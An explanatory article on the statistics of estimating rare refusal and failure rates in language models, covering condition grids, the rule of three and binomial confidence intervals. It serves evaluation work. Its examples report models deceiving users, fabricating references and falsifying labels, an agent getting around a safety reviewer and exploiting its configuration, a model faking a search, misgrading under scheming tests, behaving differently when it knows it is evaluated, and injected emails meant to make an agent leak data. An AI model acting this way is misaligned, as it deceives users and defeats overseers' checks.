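# Estimating rare refusal and failure rates in language models when not every condition can be tested

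## What is being estimated, and why can't every condition be tested?

Developers train most public language models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, and to help with the rest. This training usually works, and evaluators test models before and after release to find out how often it fails. For current models, the failure rate can be a small fraction of one percent, and it varies across many languages, subjects and ways of asking. Evaluators can't test all of these conditions often enough to count the failures directly, so they estimate the rate from a sample.

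A model can fail by complying when it should refuse or by refusing when it should help. These errors need separate tests, because a model that refused every request would never make the first error but would be useless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the developer's own safety report on a model since replaced by version 5.2, covers harmful and benign requests separately. The model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Below, a failure is whichever event the evaluator has chosen to count, and the grader is the person, program or second model that labels each response as a failure or not.

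*HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical question answering, put legitimate medical questions to four models in nine languages and collected 400 responses per language from each model. OpenAI's GPT-4o explicitly refused in 16 of its 3,600 responses (0.44%), and the newer GPT-5.4 in 2 of 3,600 (0.06%). Fourteen of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili and Zulu. An evaluator who left out those two languages would have found 2 refusals in 2,800 responses, a rate about six times lower.

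### The condition grid

Besides language, conditions can vary in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its own chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Wording matters too. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which tested models now several generations old, found refusal rates as high as 74% on a legitimate task, judging whether a text was offensive, when the task instructions left room for not answering.

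The condition grid is the set of all combinations of the factors that an evaluator varies. A cell is one combination, such as a question about medicines in Zulu, with a customer-service system prompt and an answer in bullet points. A run is one prompt sent to the model and one graded response. A full factorial evaluation puts runs in every cell, which is feasible on a small grid. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covered five categories of harm in ten languages with two models, which makes 50 cells per model. But every new factor multiplies the total, so adding ten system prompts and ten formats to that study would have raised it to 5,000 cells per model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls crossing all possible factors "combinatorially expensive".

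The running grid is an invented example with 10 languages, 10 system prompts, 10 topics and 10 formats, which combine into 10,000 equally weighted cells. When one particular language, system prompt and topic occur together, the model fails on one run in ten, whatever the format, so there are ten bad cells. In each of the other 9,990 cells, it fails once in 100,000 runs. The evaluator doesn't know how often the model fails in any cell and can do only 20,000 runs, or two per cell.

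Testing every cell properly would take about 10^10 runs, because seeing about ten failures in one ordinary cell takes about a million runs and there are nearly 10,000 such cells. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). If each response is 500 tokens long, the output would cost about $400 for the 20,000 runs and about $200 million for the 10^10 runs.

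Evaluators can test fewer conditions by starting from a default setting and changing one factor at a time. On the running grid, this takes 37 cells instead of 10,000, but it misses the bad combination unless the default already contains at least two of its three ingredients. Whether this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. When Messing analysed a safety benchmark, a design with three prompt wordings and three graders cut the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) by 49% at nine times the original cost, while the full factorial cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost. Three-way combinations of factors made a negligible difference to those scores. This is good evidence against using full factorials to measure an average score, but much weaker evidence about rare failures, which may occur only in a three-way combination, as they do in the running grid.

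### Three sources of chance

Two evaluators can test the same model with the same budget and get different failure rates without either making a mistake. They may have drawn different cells, or different prompts within the same cell. Even if they sent identical prompts, they may have received different responses, because a model normally picks each token partly at random.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the chance in the choice of question from the chance in the response to a given question, and shows that the two variances add up to the total. Applying the same rule once more, with cells as an outer layer, gives

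total variance = variance between cells + average variance between prompts within a cell + average variance between responses to one prompt.

The split is useful because extra runs of one kind reduce only some of the terms. Sending one prompt a thousand times gives a precise estimate of the behaviour on that prompt but does not reduce the other two terms.

The third term is easy to underrate because a request can look safe when the evaluator samples only one response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested 313 harmful requests, none of them worded to get around the model's training. They first collected one response to each using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses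 to each request at the ordinary random setting, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful response. For Phi-4, another open model, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

### Four quantities that share the name "failure rate"

The cell rate is the probability that one run in a given cell ends in failure. The grid rate is the average of the cell rates, weighted by each cell's weight. On the running grid, the ten bad cells contribute 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the sum and the 9,990 ordinary ones contribute 9,990 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.1. Dividing the sum by 10,000 cells gives a grid rate of about 1.1 in 10,000. The bad cells are a thousandth of the grid but account for 91% of the grid rate.

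The worst-cell rate is the highest cell rate in the grid, here 0.1, which is about 900 times the grid rate. It may be the only rate that matters to someone who speaks the affected language and uses the affected product, or to an attacker, who can search for the bad cell and keep using it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on catastrophic failures too rare for random sampling to find, gives a related reason to care about tiny rates, because a tiny probability can rise a lot when the inputs shift.

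A third quantity is the share of cells whose rate exceeds some threshold. In the running example, this share is 0.1% of the grid at a threshold of 1 in 100 and the whole grid at 1 in a million. The share can't be interpreted unless the evaluator states the threshold, and it doesn't show how far above the threshold the rates are.

The last is the rate for one fixed prompt, which Angell and colleagues estimate. It is narrower than a cell rate because a cell contains many possible prompts. A cell rate of 0.1 could mean that every prompt in the cell fails one time in ten, or that a tenth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a request can shift its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a very precise estimate for one prompt may still be a poor guide to the rate for its cell.

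Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, draw similar distinctions for individual prompts, but their "worst-query risk" is easy to confuse with the worst-cell rate. Worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among n prompts sampled from some distribution, so it tends to grow as n grows, whereas the worst-cell rate of a fixed grid does not depend on the number of runs. They also track the probability of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets a single response. For the example grid, with one run in every cell, that probability is about 68%. So "1.1 in 10,000", "one in ten" and "more likely than not" are all correct descriptions of the same model on the same grid, and readers can't tell which quantity a reported failure rate refers to unless the report names it.

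### Where the weights come from

Users do not spread their requests evenly over languages and topics, so equal weights are only a convenience for whoever designed the grid. If the ten bad cells received 1% of real requests, instead of the 0.1% that equal weighting gives them, the overall rate would be about 1 in 1,000. If they received one request in 100,000, the rate would be about 1.1 in 100,000. These rates differ by a factor of about ninety, even though the model is the same.

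One way to get realistic weights is to sample from real use, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the unreleased model write the next response, which a grader then labelled. The researchers don't need to assign weights, because a kind of request that makes up 2% of the traffic will make up about 2% of the sample.

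Their results show that the same model can have very different failure rates depending on how prompts are weighted. OpenAI also keeps a test set called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed hateful content on 5.7% of that set. In actual use the rate was 39.0 per 100,000 responses, roughly 146 times lower, and the simulation had forecast 25.1. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compliance with requests about violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in actual use, even though it rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on Challenging Prompts. Among the disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%.

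The hard test set is still a valid measure of how a model handles difficult inputs, but its percentages don't forecast how often users will see failures. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that a failure probability is a property of a model and a distribution of prompts together. They generate their own prompts artificially and present the resulting probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, explicitly warning against reading them as rates in deployment.

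Weighting by deployment traffic gives few runs to a cell that few people visit, however badly the model behaves there. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Outsiders also lack access to the traffic data. When the same team substituted WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data, which is a smaller loss of accuracy than one might have feared. Traffic also changes, so last month's weights are only an estimate of next month's.

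### Estimates, intervals and honesty

An estimator is a rule for turning the results of a study into a number. The simplest is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws runs at random from the distribution of interest and reports the share that fail. Bias and variance describe how well an estimator would perform if the whole study were repeated many times with fresh random draws. Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true value, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average.

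Monte Carlo sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the grid rate if it draws cells in proportion to their weights, but a single estimate can still be far from the true rate. On the running grid, 20,000 runs produce 2.2 failures on average. A study with no failures would give an estimate of zero, and one with five would give an estimate more than twice the true rate.

More runs reduce variance but not bias. In the OpenAI study, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which would remain in a simulation ten times as large.

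A single estimate can be far from the true value, so evaluators report it with a confidence interval, a range that a fixed rule computes from the data and that is labelled with a level such as 95%. Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the rule's interval contains the true value, so it cannot be determined from one interval. A rule labelled 95% should have 95% coverage, but often it does not. Messing simulated evaluations whose intervals accounted for the choice of test items but not the choice of prompt wording and grader. Coverage got worse as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the ignored choices stayed the same size.

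An interval's coverage also depends on which true value the evaluator wants to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval because the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample. Two models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Similarly, an evaluator who wrote five prompts per cell may want the failure rate on those five or on all the prompts users might send, and one interval will not generally have the right coverage for both.

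An honest interval is one whose coverage is at least its stated level whatever the true rates are. Many rules reach 95% coverage when failures are common or the cells are similar, but fall short when failures are rare and the cells differ. The range from 0 to 1 always contains the true rate, so it is more useful to compare the widths of honest intervals than to ask only whether an interval is honest. Honest coverage is still a demanding requirement for a grid. A second grid in which all 10,000 cells fail at 1.1 in 10,000 would have the same grid rate as the grid in the running example, but a worst-cell rate about 900 times lower. An evaluator with 20,000 runs does not know beforehand which grid is the real one, so an honest interval has to keep its stated coverage on both.

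## What can random sampling show when failures are few or absent?

Random sampling can give an honest interval for the grid rate on either of these grids. Suppose that for every run the evaluator picks a cell at random, takes a fresh prompt from it and collects one response. Before the cell is chosen, the probability that the run fails is the grid rate, which is 1.1 in 10,000 on both grids. The number of failures X in n such runs therefore follows the binomial distribution,

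P(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x),

where p is the grid rate and C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x runs out of n. The differences between cells do not appear in the formula. They matter again if the evaluator reuses cells or prompts, for instance by putting many runs on a few cells.

### How many runs a given precision takes

The estimate X/n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error ε, which for small p is about 1/√(np). Solving for n gives

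n ≈ 1/(p · ε²).

Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the evaluator sees. Reducing the relative error to 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are.

| Relative error | Expected failures | Runs at a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Runs at a rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| 20% | 25 | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
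| 10% | 100 | 100,000 | 10 million |

These figures are for one standard error. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, which multiplies n by 1.96², or about 3.84. For an interval that extends 40% of the rate in each direction, McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculate sample sizes of about 24,000 runs at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 2.4 million at 1 in 100,000.

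For the example grid, the 2.2 failures expected in 20,000 runs give a relative error of about 67%. Reducing that to 10% would take about 910,000 runs, or roughly $18,000 at the price used earlier. A large developer could easily pay this for one model. The runs would give a good estimate of the grid rate but very little else, since each cell would get only 91 of them.

To use the formula, the evaluator must guess p before choosing n. A common workaround is to fix the margin in percentage points and assume a rate of one half, the worst case for that kind of margin. A margin of four points then requires about 600 runs. McGrath and Burke calculate that, with this sample size, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate 45% of the time when that rate is 1 in 1,000, and 6% of the time when it is 1 in 10,000.

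### Intervals of zero width, and the rule of three

The usual interval is the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = x/n.

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws has a roughly bell-shaped distribution. It also uses the estimate p̂ in place of the unknown p to calculate the standard error. If the evaluator sees no failures, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, so the interval contains only zero and misses any true rate above zero. In 600 runs at a rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 45% chance of at least one failure, so the interval's coverage is also about 45%. On the running grid, there is an 11% chance of no failure in 20,000 runs, so coverage is about 89%.

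The interval is also poor when there are a few failures. With one, two or three, its lower end is below zero, which is impossible for a rate. Bootstrapping does not help when there are no failures, because it resamples the observed data many times, and resampling a list of zeros only produces more zeros. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, points out that both the bootstrap interval and the one based on Student's t-distribution can collapse to [0, 0] in this case.

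A better interval for zero failures comes directly from the binomial formula. The probability of no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator looks for the rate at which this probability is 5%, because at any higher rate a clean result would be more surprising still:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
p ≈ 3/n,

where the last step uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. This is the rule of three: after n runs with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers use it for complications that no patient has yet had. As *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts, Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

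The 3/n limit is one-sided, so all of the permitted 5% error is on one side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, and with no failures its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. For 20,000 runs and no failures, the one-sided limit is 1.5 in 10,000 and the two-sided limit is 1.8 in 10,000. Both are above the running grid's true rate of 1.1 in 10,000.

These limits apply to the grid rate but barely constrain the worst-cell rate. A single cell that failed on every run would add only 1 in 10,000 to the grid rate, which is within either limit. If the evaluator picks cells at random, there is a 14% chance that none of the 20,000 runs lands in that cell.

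The rule also gives the number of runs needed to support a safety claim. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 runs with no failures, and 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000. A model will pass such a test reliably only if its true rate is well below the threshold. Even if the true rate is a tenth of the threshold, there is a 26% chance of at least one failure, and a single failure raises the one-sided limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The evaluator must also fix n beforehand, because stopping when a failure appears, or adding runs because one did, changes the probabilities behind the formula.

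### Exact, Wilson and Beta intervals

Clopper and Pearson published the standard exact interval in 1934. It extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any number of failures. If x failures are observed, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which x or more would. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the interval to the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. In their example, the model gave no harmful response at a low temperature, a setting that makes its choice of tokens less random, so the lower end stayed at zero. Partly because ordinary sampling can't give a positive lower limit until it produces a failure, they propose a guided search of the model's possible outputs.

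The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error differently. For each candidate rate p, it uses the standard error that p itself implies, and it keeps p if the observed share of failures is within 1.96 of those standard errors. With z = 1.96, this works out to

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4).

After no failures its upper end is about 3.8/n, close to the exact one.

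The third interval is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rates, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). The range between its 2.5% and 97.5% points is a 95% credible interval. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the rate, given the prior and the data.

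The table shows all four intervals for 20,000 runs, in failures per 100,000. The true grid rate in the running example is 11 per 100,000.

| Failures seen | Normal approximation | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 18.4 | 0 to 19.2 | 0.13 to 18.4 |
| 2 | −3.9 to 23.9 | 1.2 to 36.1 | 2.7 to 36.5 | 3.1 to 36.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 to 39.6 | 5.4 to 51.2 | 7.8 to 51.4 | 8.1 to 51.2 |

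With two failures, a typical result, the exact interval runs from 1.2 to 36 failures per 100,000, a 30-fold range. An evaluator could not tell from this study whether the true failure rate was one-eighth of the estimate or three times the estimate.

Only the Clopper–Pearson interval is guaranteed to contain the true failure rate at least 95% of the time at every sample size, provided that the runs are independent and share the same failure probability. It is usually wider than necessary because failures come in whole numbers, so no rule can give exactly 95% coverage at every rate. With n runs, its upper end is never below 3.7/n. If the true rate is lower than that, the interval can only miss by being too high, and its coverage is at least 97.5%. McGrath and Burke estimate that this interval requires about 40% more runs for the same margin.

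The 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate close to 95% of the time at most rates, but less often at some very low ones. Suppose the true rate is 0.88 in 100,000 and the evaluator does 20,000 runs. There is a 16% chance of at least one failure, and even one failure puts the lower end of the interval above the true rate, so the interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time.

The Beta interval can do much worse, with coverage as low as zero. After no failures, its lower end is 1.3 in a million (0.13 per 100,000 in the table). If the true rate is 1 in a million, the interval misses it in every possible study. This happens because the interval cuts 2.5% off each end of the posterior even when the most plausible rate is zero. A highest-density interval, which keeps the most probable rates, starts at zero after no failures and avoids the problem.

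The Beta interval's guarantee holds only on average. If true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, exactly 95% of such intervals would contain them. This assumption is strange for a model that has been through safety training, because it gives a rate below 1 in 1,000 only a 1 in 1,000 chance before any testing. With 20,000 runs, the data mostly outweigh the prior at the upper limit, which is why the Beta and exact upper limits agree, but they can't outweigh it at the lower limit when there are hardly any failures.

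### Coverage in simulated evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), measured the coverage of such intervals on small tests. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 independent datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 datasets, and they repeated this with five random seeds. Because they had set each true rate, they could count how many intervals contained it.

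Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of the stated level. Coverage for the Wilson and Bayesian (Beta) intervals stayed close to that level at all four sample sizes, and coverage for the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval was above it. The authors therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over the exact interval, which they consider too wide in practice.

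That advice is sensible for a benchmark on which models score 60% or 80%, but the evidence for it is weaker when failures are rare. Bowyer and colleagues spread the true rates evenly, so only about one in fifty was within a percentage point of 0 or 1, and the average coverage figures mostly reflect events that are not rare. They also ran tests with true rates fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, but even 0.95 means a failure rate of 5%. The 84% and zero coverage calculated above occur at failure rates thousands of times lower. If a safety limit must hold whatever the true rate is, the evaluator should use Clopper–Pearson and accept wider intervals.

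Their second experiment dropped the assumption that questions are independent. Many tests contain clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misinterprets the passage will tend to get all of them wrong. The simulation drew each cluster's success rate from a Beta distribution around the overall rate, and also drew the amount of variation between clusters at random.

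Clustering reduces the amount of information in a sample. If each cluster has m runs and the correlation between two runs in the same cluster is ρ, then n runs are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which statisticians call the effective sample size. With ten questions per cluster and a correlation of 0.5, 100 questions are worth about 18.

The intervals that ignored the clusters, including Wilson and Clopper–Pearson, had the wrong coverage, and Clopper–Pearson's guarantee no longer applied. The usual correction, a clustered standard error, also failed on small samples. It adds a term for how results within each cluster vary together, but that term is also zero when every result is the same, so a test with no failures still gets an interval of zero width. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own rate had the right coverage at every sample size.

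The simulated clusters varied in exactly the way this model assumed, which gave it an advantage. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of the overall rate, coverage stayed close to ideal, but the clusters still followed the same kind of Beta distribution. The experiment therefore gives good reason to take clusters into account, but less reason to expect the model to perform as well on a grid where ten cells in 10,000 cause nearly all the failures.

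In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) studied a similar problem, in which each person in a dataset had written several texts. She found that the formula-based intervals were accurate only after correcting both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom depend on the number of people, so the interval is wider when there are few people. Both corrections are hard to make when failures are very rare, since an evaluator can't estimate the correlation between failures without seeing any.

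### Few and zero failures in published evaluations

OpenAI (2024) reported an early large count in the system card for its o1 model. It used an older model, GPT-4o, to check o1's reasoning and answers to synthetic prompts and flag any that looked deceptive. GPT-4o flagged 180 of 102,443 responses, which OpenAI reported as 0.17%. The exact 95% interval is 0.15% to 0.20%, and with 180 failures the normal approximation gives almost the same interval.

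The rates for the smaller categories are less certain. In 43 of the flagged responses, the model appeared to knowingly make up information, such as references. The interval for that rate is 0.030% to 0.057%, a range of nearly a factor of two. OpenAI also reported that the monitor found no case of o1 deceiving a user except to satisfy the request. By the rule of three, this monitor would detect such cases in fewer than about 2.9 in 100,000 responses to prompts of this kind. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small validation set, so its errors could easily outnumber the real cases, and none of these intervals accounts for those errors.

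A 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues also found no failures, in a smaller sample. It tested training against scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite its finding that a version of OpenAI's o4-mini with this training never misgraded in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the misgrading rate is 1.1 in 1,000. A rate as high as the 0.17% in the o1 card is very unlikely, because fewer than 1% of such evaluations would then show zero failures. But a model that misgraded once in 10,000 runs would still show zero failures about three times out of four.

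Zero observed failures have become common in tests of more recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of Auto-review, a system in which a second model checks certain commands from a coding agent and blocks the unsafe ones. Each run starts just after a block, and the agent fails if it retries a similar command or tries to get around the reviewer. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 5% of runs and exploited gaps in the reviewer's configuration in 0.3%. GPT-6 Astra made no attempt of either kind (0.0%).

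The test description gives percentages but not the number of runs, so a reader can't apply the rule of three directly. However, the 0.3% figure implies at least 286 runs, because no share of fewer runs rounds to 0.3%. If Astra also had at least 286 runs, its 95% upper limit is about 1% or lower. That would be ample evidence of improvement on Sol's 5%, but it might not be evidence of improvement on the more serious behaviour, because a model that exploited the reviewer in 0.3% of runs would show no such case in 286 runs 42% of the time.

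The same card also reports sample sizes for other zero results. In a test by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged no action at the highest severity level, which is for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI also used misleading hints to test an always-on agent product built on Astra, and reported a misalignment rate of 0.00% across 151 tasks. The table applies the rule of three to these zero results and the o4-mini result, treating the runs as independent.

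| Evaluation with no failures | Runs | 95% upper limit | Chance of no failures if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on agent, misleading hints | 151 | 2% | 98.5% |
| o4-mini, misgrading | 2,800 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 75.6% |
| Astra, false labels after a warning | 20,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 13.5% |
| Astra, highest-severity flags | 54,218 | 5.5 in 100,000 | 0.4% |

The data in the first row are compatible with a rate of nearly 2%, so writing the result as 0.00% misleadingly suggests that it is accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point.

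Apollo's zero is the most informative of the four because it has a comparison group. If the explanation had made no difference, the 20,000 runs would have produced about 34 false labels, and the chance of seeing none would have been negligible. The result is therefore evidence that the explanation had an effect in that test. Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about how well aligned the model is, partly because Astra often stated in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error under the conditions tested, and more runs under those conditions would not show how the model behaves when it believes that nobody is testing it. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a similar caution to the card, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

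The appropriate n can also be uncertain even when the number of runs is known. In another test of the always-on agent, OpenAI ran it 100 times and sent it 500 simulated emails in each run, including 166 attacks that tried to make it leak data or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If the emails are independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.018%. But the same agent receives every email in a run, and the first few attacks may have made it more likely to resist later ones. If the attacks in a run all succeed or fail together, the sample is effectively 100 runs, and the upper limit is 3%. With no successes to compare, the data can't show which limit is closer to the truth.

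## What changes when a few conditions cause most of the failures?

Runs from the same cell can be correlated, like emails from the same agent in OpenAI's test. The correlation is stronger when the cells' rates differ more. Cell rates are heavy-tailed when a small share of the cells accounts for most of the grid rate, as the ten bad cells do on the running grid.

Statisticians usually reserve "heavy-tailed" for quantities with no upper limit, such as the cost of an earthquake, where one observation can exceed all the others combined. A failure rate can't go above 1, so here "heavy" means only that a few cells account for most of the average. A valid interval for the grid rate is possible only because of this upper limit.

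### How unequal failure rates are in real models

Angell and colleagues compared one greedy response with 10,000 random ones on five open models, including the two already mentioned. The table gives the share of the 313 requests that received a harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | At least one of 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
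| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the ranking of the models depends on the number of responses per request. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few responses, but less safe after about 1,000.

The table doesn't show how much of the average comes from the worst requests, though the experiment with rewordings comes closer to showing it. xAI's Grok-3 wrote 25 harmless rewordings of each request except four, which it refused to reword. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful response to each wording, using a method that works for rates too low to measure by direct counting. On one request, the probability rose from about 1 in a million for the original wording to 19% for the worst rewording with Phi-4, from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1 in 5,000 to 45% with Qwen2.5-7B.

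Suppose a cell consisted of Phi-4's 26 wordings of this request, all equally likely. The worst wording alone would give the cell a rate of at least 0.7%, about 8,000 times the rate for the original wording. An evaluator who tested only the original would have had almost no chance of noticing the higher rate.

These comparisons overstate the effect of a typical rewording because they compare the worst of 25 rewordings with a single original. The smallest probabilities are also impossible to confirm by counting harmful responses, but counting does show that the high ones are not an artefact of the estimator. When the researchers took 100 requests and sampled 100 responses to each, 11% of the original wordings drew a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

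This evidence is about prompts, and there is less evidence about whole cells. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o's refusals were concentrated in Swahili and Zulu, which suggests that failures can concentrate in a few cells too.

### Why fresh random cells keep the interval honest

As long as every run draws a fresh random cell, the number of failures stays binomial, and the variance formula shows why unequal cells don't matter. Let c be the rate of a randomly chosen cell, p the grid rate, and E the average over cells. The variance of one run's result is

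Var(c) + E[c(1 − c)] = p(1 − p).

The left side adds the variance between cells to the average variance within them. Making the cells more unequal raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount. On the running grid, the two terms are 1 and 10 per 100,000. On a grid where every cell has a rate of 1.1 in 10,000, they are 0 and 11 per 100,000. The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage guarantee therefore holds on both grids.

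The terms stop cancelling when several runs share a cell. With k random cells and m runs in each, the variance of the estimated grid rate is

(Var(c) + E[c(1 − c)]/m)/k.

More runs per cell shrink only the second term. Evaluators still have a reason to reuse cells, because a new cell may need a translation or a new system prompt, while another run in an existing cell uses only more tokens.

Suppose an evaluator with ten times the usual budget picks 200 random cells and does 1,000 runs in each. The chance of missing all ten bad cells is 0.999^200, or 82%. A typical study that misses them finds two failures in 200,000 runs, both from ordinary cells. If the evaluator treats the runs as independent, the exact 95% interval is 0.12 to 3.6 failures per 100,000, well below the true rate of 11.

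Most of the other 18% of studies include one bad cell, which adds about 100 failures. The interval then extends from about 42 to 62 per 100,000, well above the true rate. So an interval labelled 95% misses the true rate in almost every study. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare large overestimates balance the common underestimates, but that doesn't help someone who runs the study only once.

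The correlation between two runs in the same cell is Var(c)/(p(1 − p)), about 0.09 here, so the 200,000 runs have an effective sample size of only about 2,200. The evaluator can't learn this from a study that missed the bad cells. If the study's two failures are in different cells, the clustered standard error is 0.7 per 100,000, the same as the ordinary one.

A sounder alternative is to treat each cell's average as one observation, which leaves 200 observations between 0 and 1. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) analyses an interval for this kind of data. The interval's guarantee holds at any sample size and requires only that the observations are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have the same mean. The table compares this interval with the alternatives, in failures per 100,000.

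| Design and interval | Typical failures | 95% interval | Studies in which it contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 runs, each in a fresh random cell; exact interval | 22 | 6.9 to 16.7 | At least 95% |
| 200 cells with 1,000 runs each; exact interval, ignoring the cells | 2 | 0.12 to 3.6 | Almost none |
| 200 cells with 1,000 runs each; Gaffke interval on cell averages | 2 | 0.12 to 1,800 | At least 95% |

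The Gaffke interval's upper end is 1.8%, because if 1.8% of a grid's cells always failed, 200 random draws would still miss all of them 2.5% of the time. A single run in each of the 200 sampled cells, with no failures, would give the same upper end. The other 999 runs per cell don't lower it, because a valid limit has to allow for cells with very high failure rates that the evaluator never sampled. A narrower interval from the same data requires an assumption about those unsampled cells, such as the Beta distribution of cluster rates in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues.

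### What it costs to find a bad cell

A sample of k random cells includes at least one from the worst 0.1% of the grid with probability 1 − 0.999^k. This is 18% for 200 cells and 63% for 1,000, and it reaches 95% at about 3,000. The rule of three also gives 3,000 (3/0.001).

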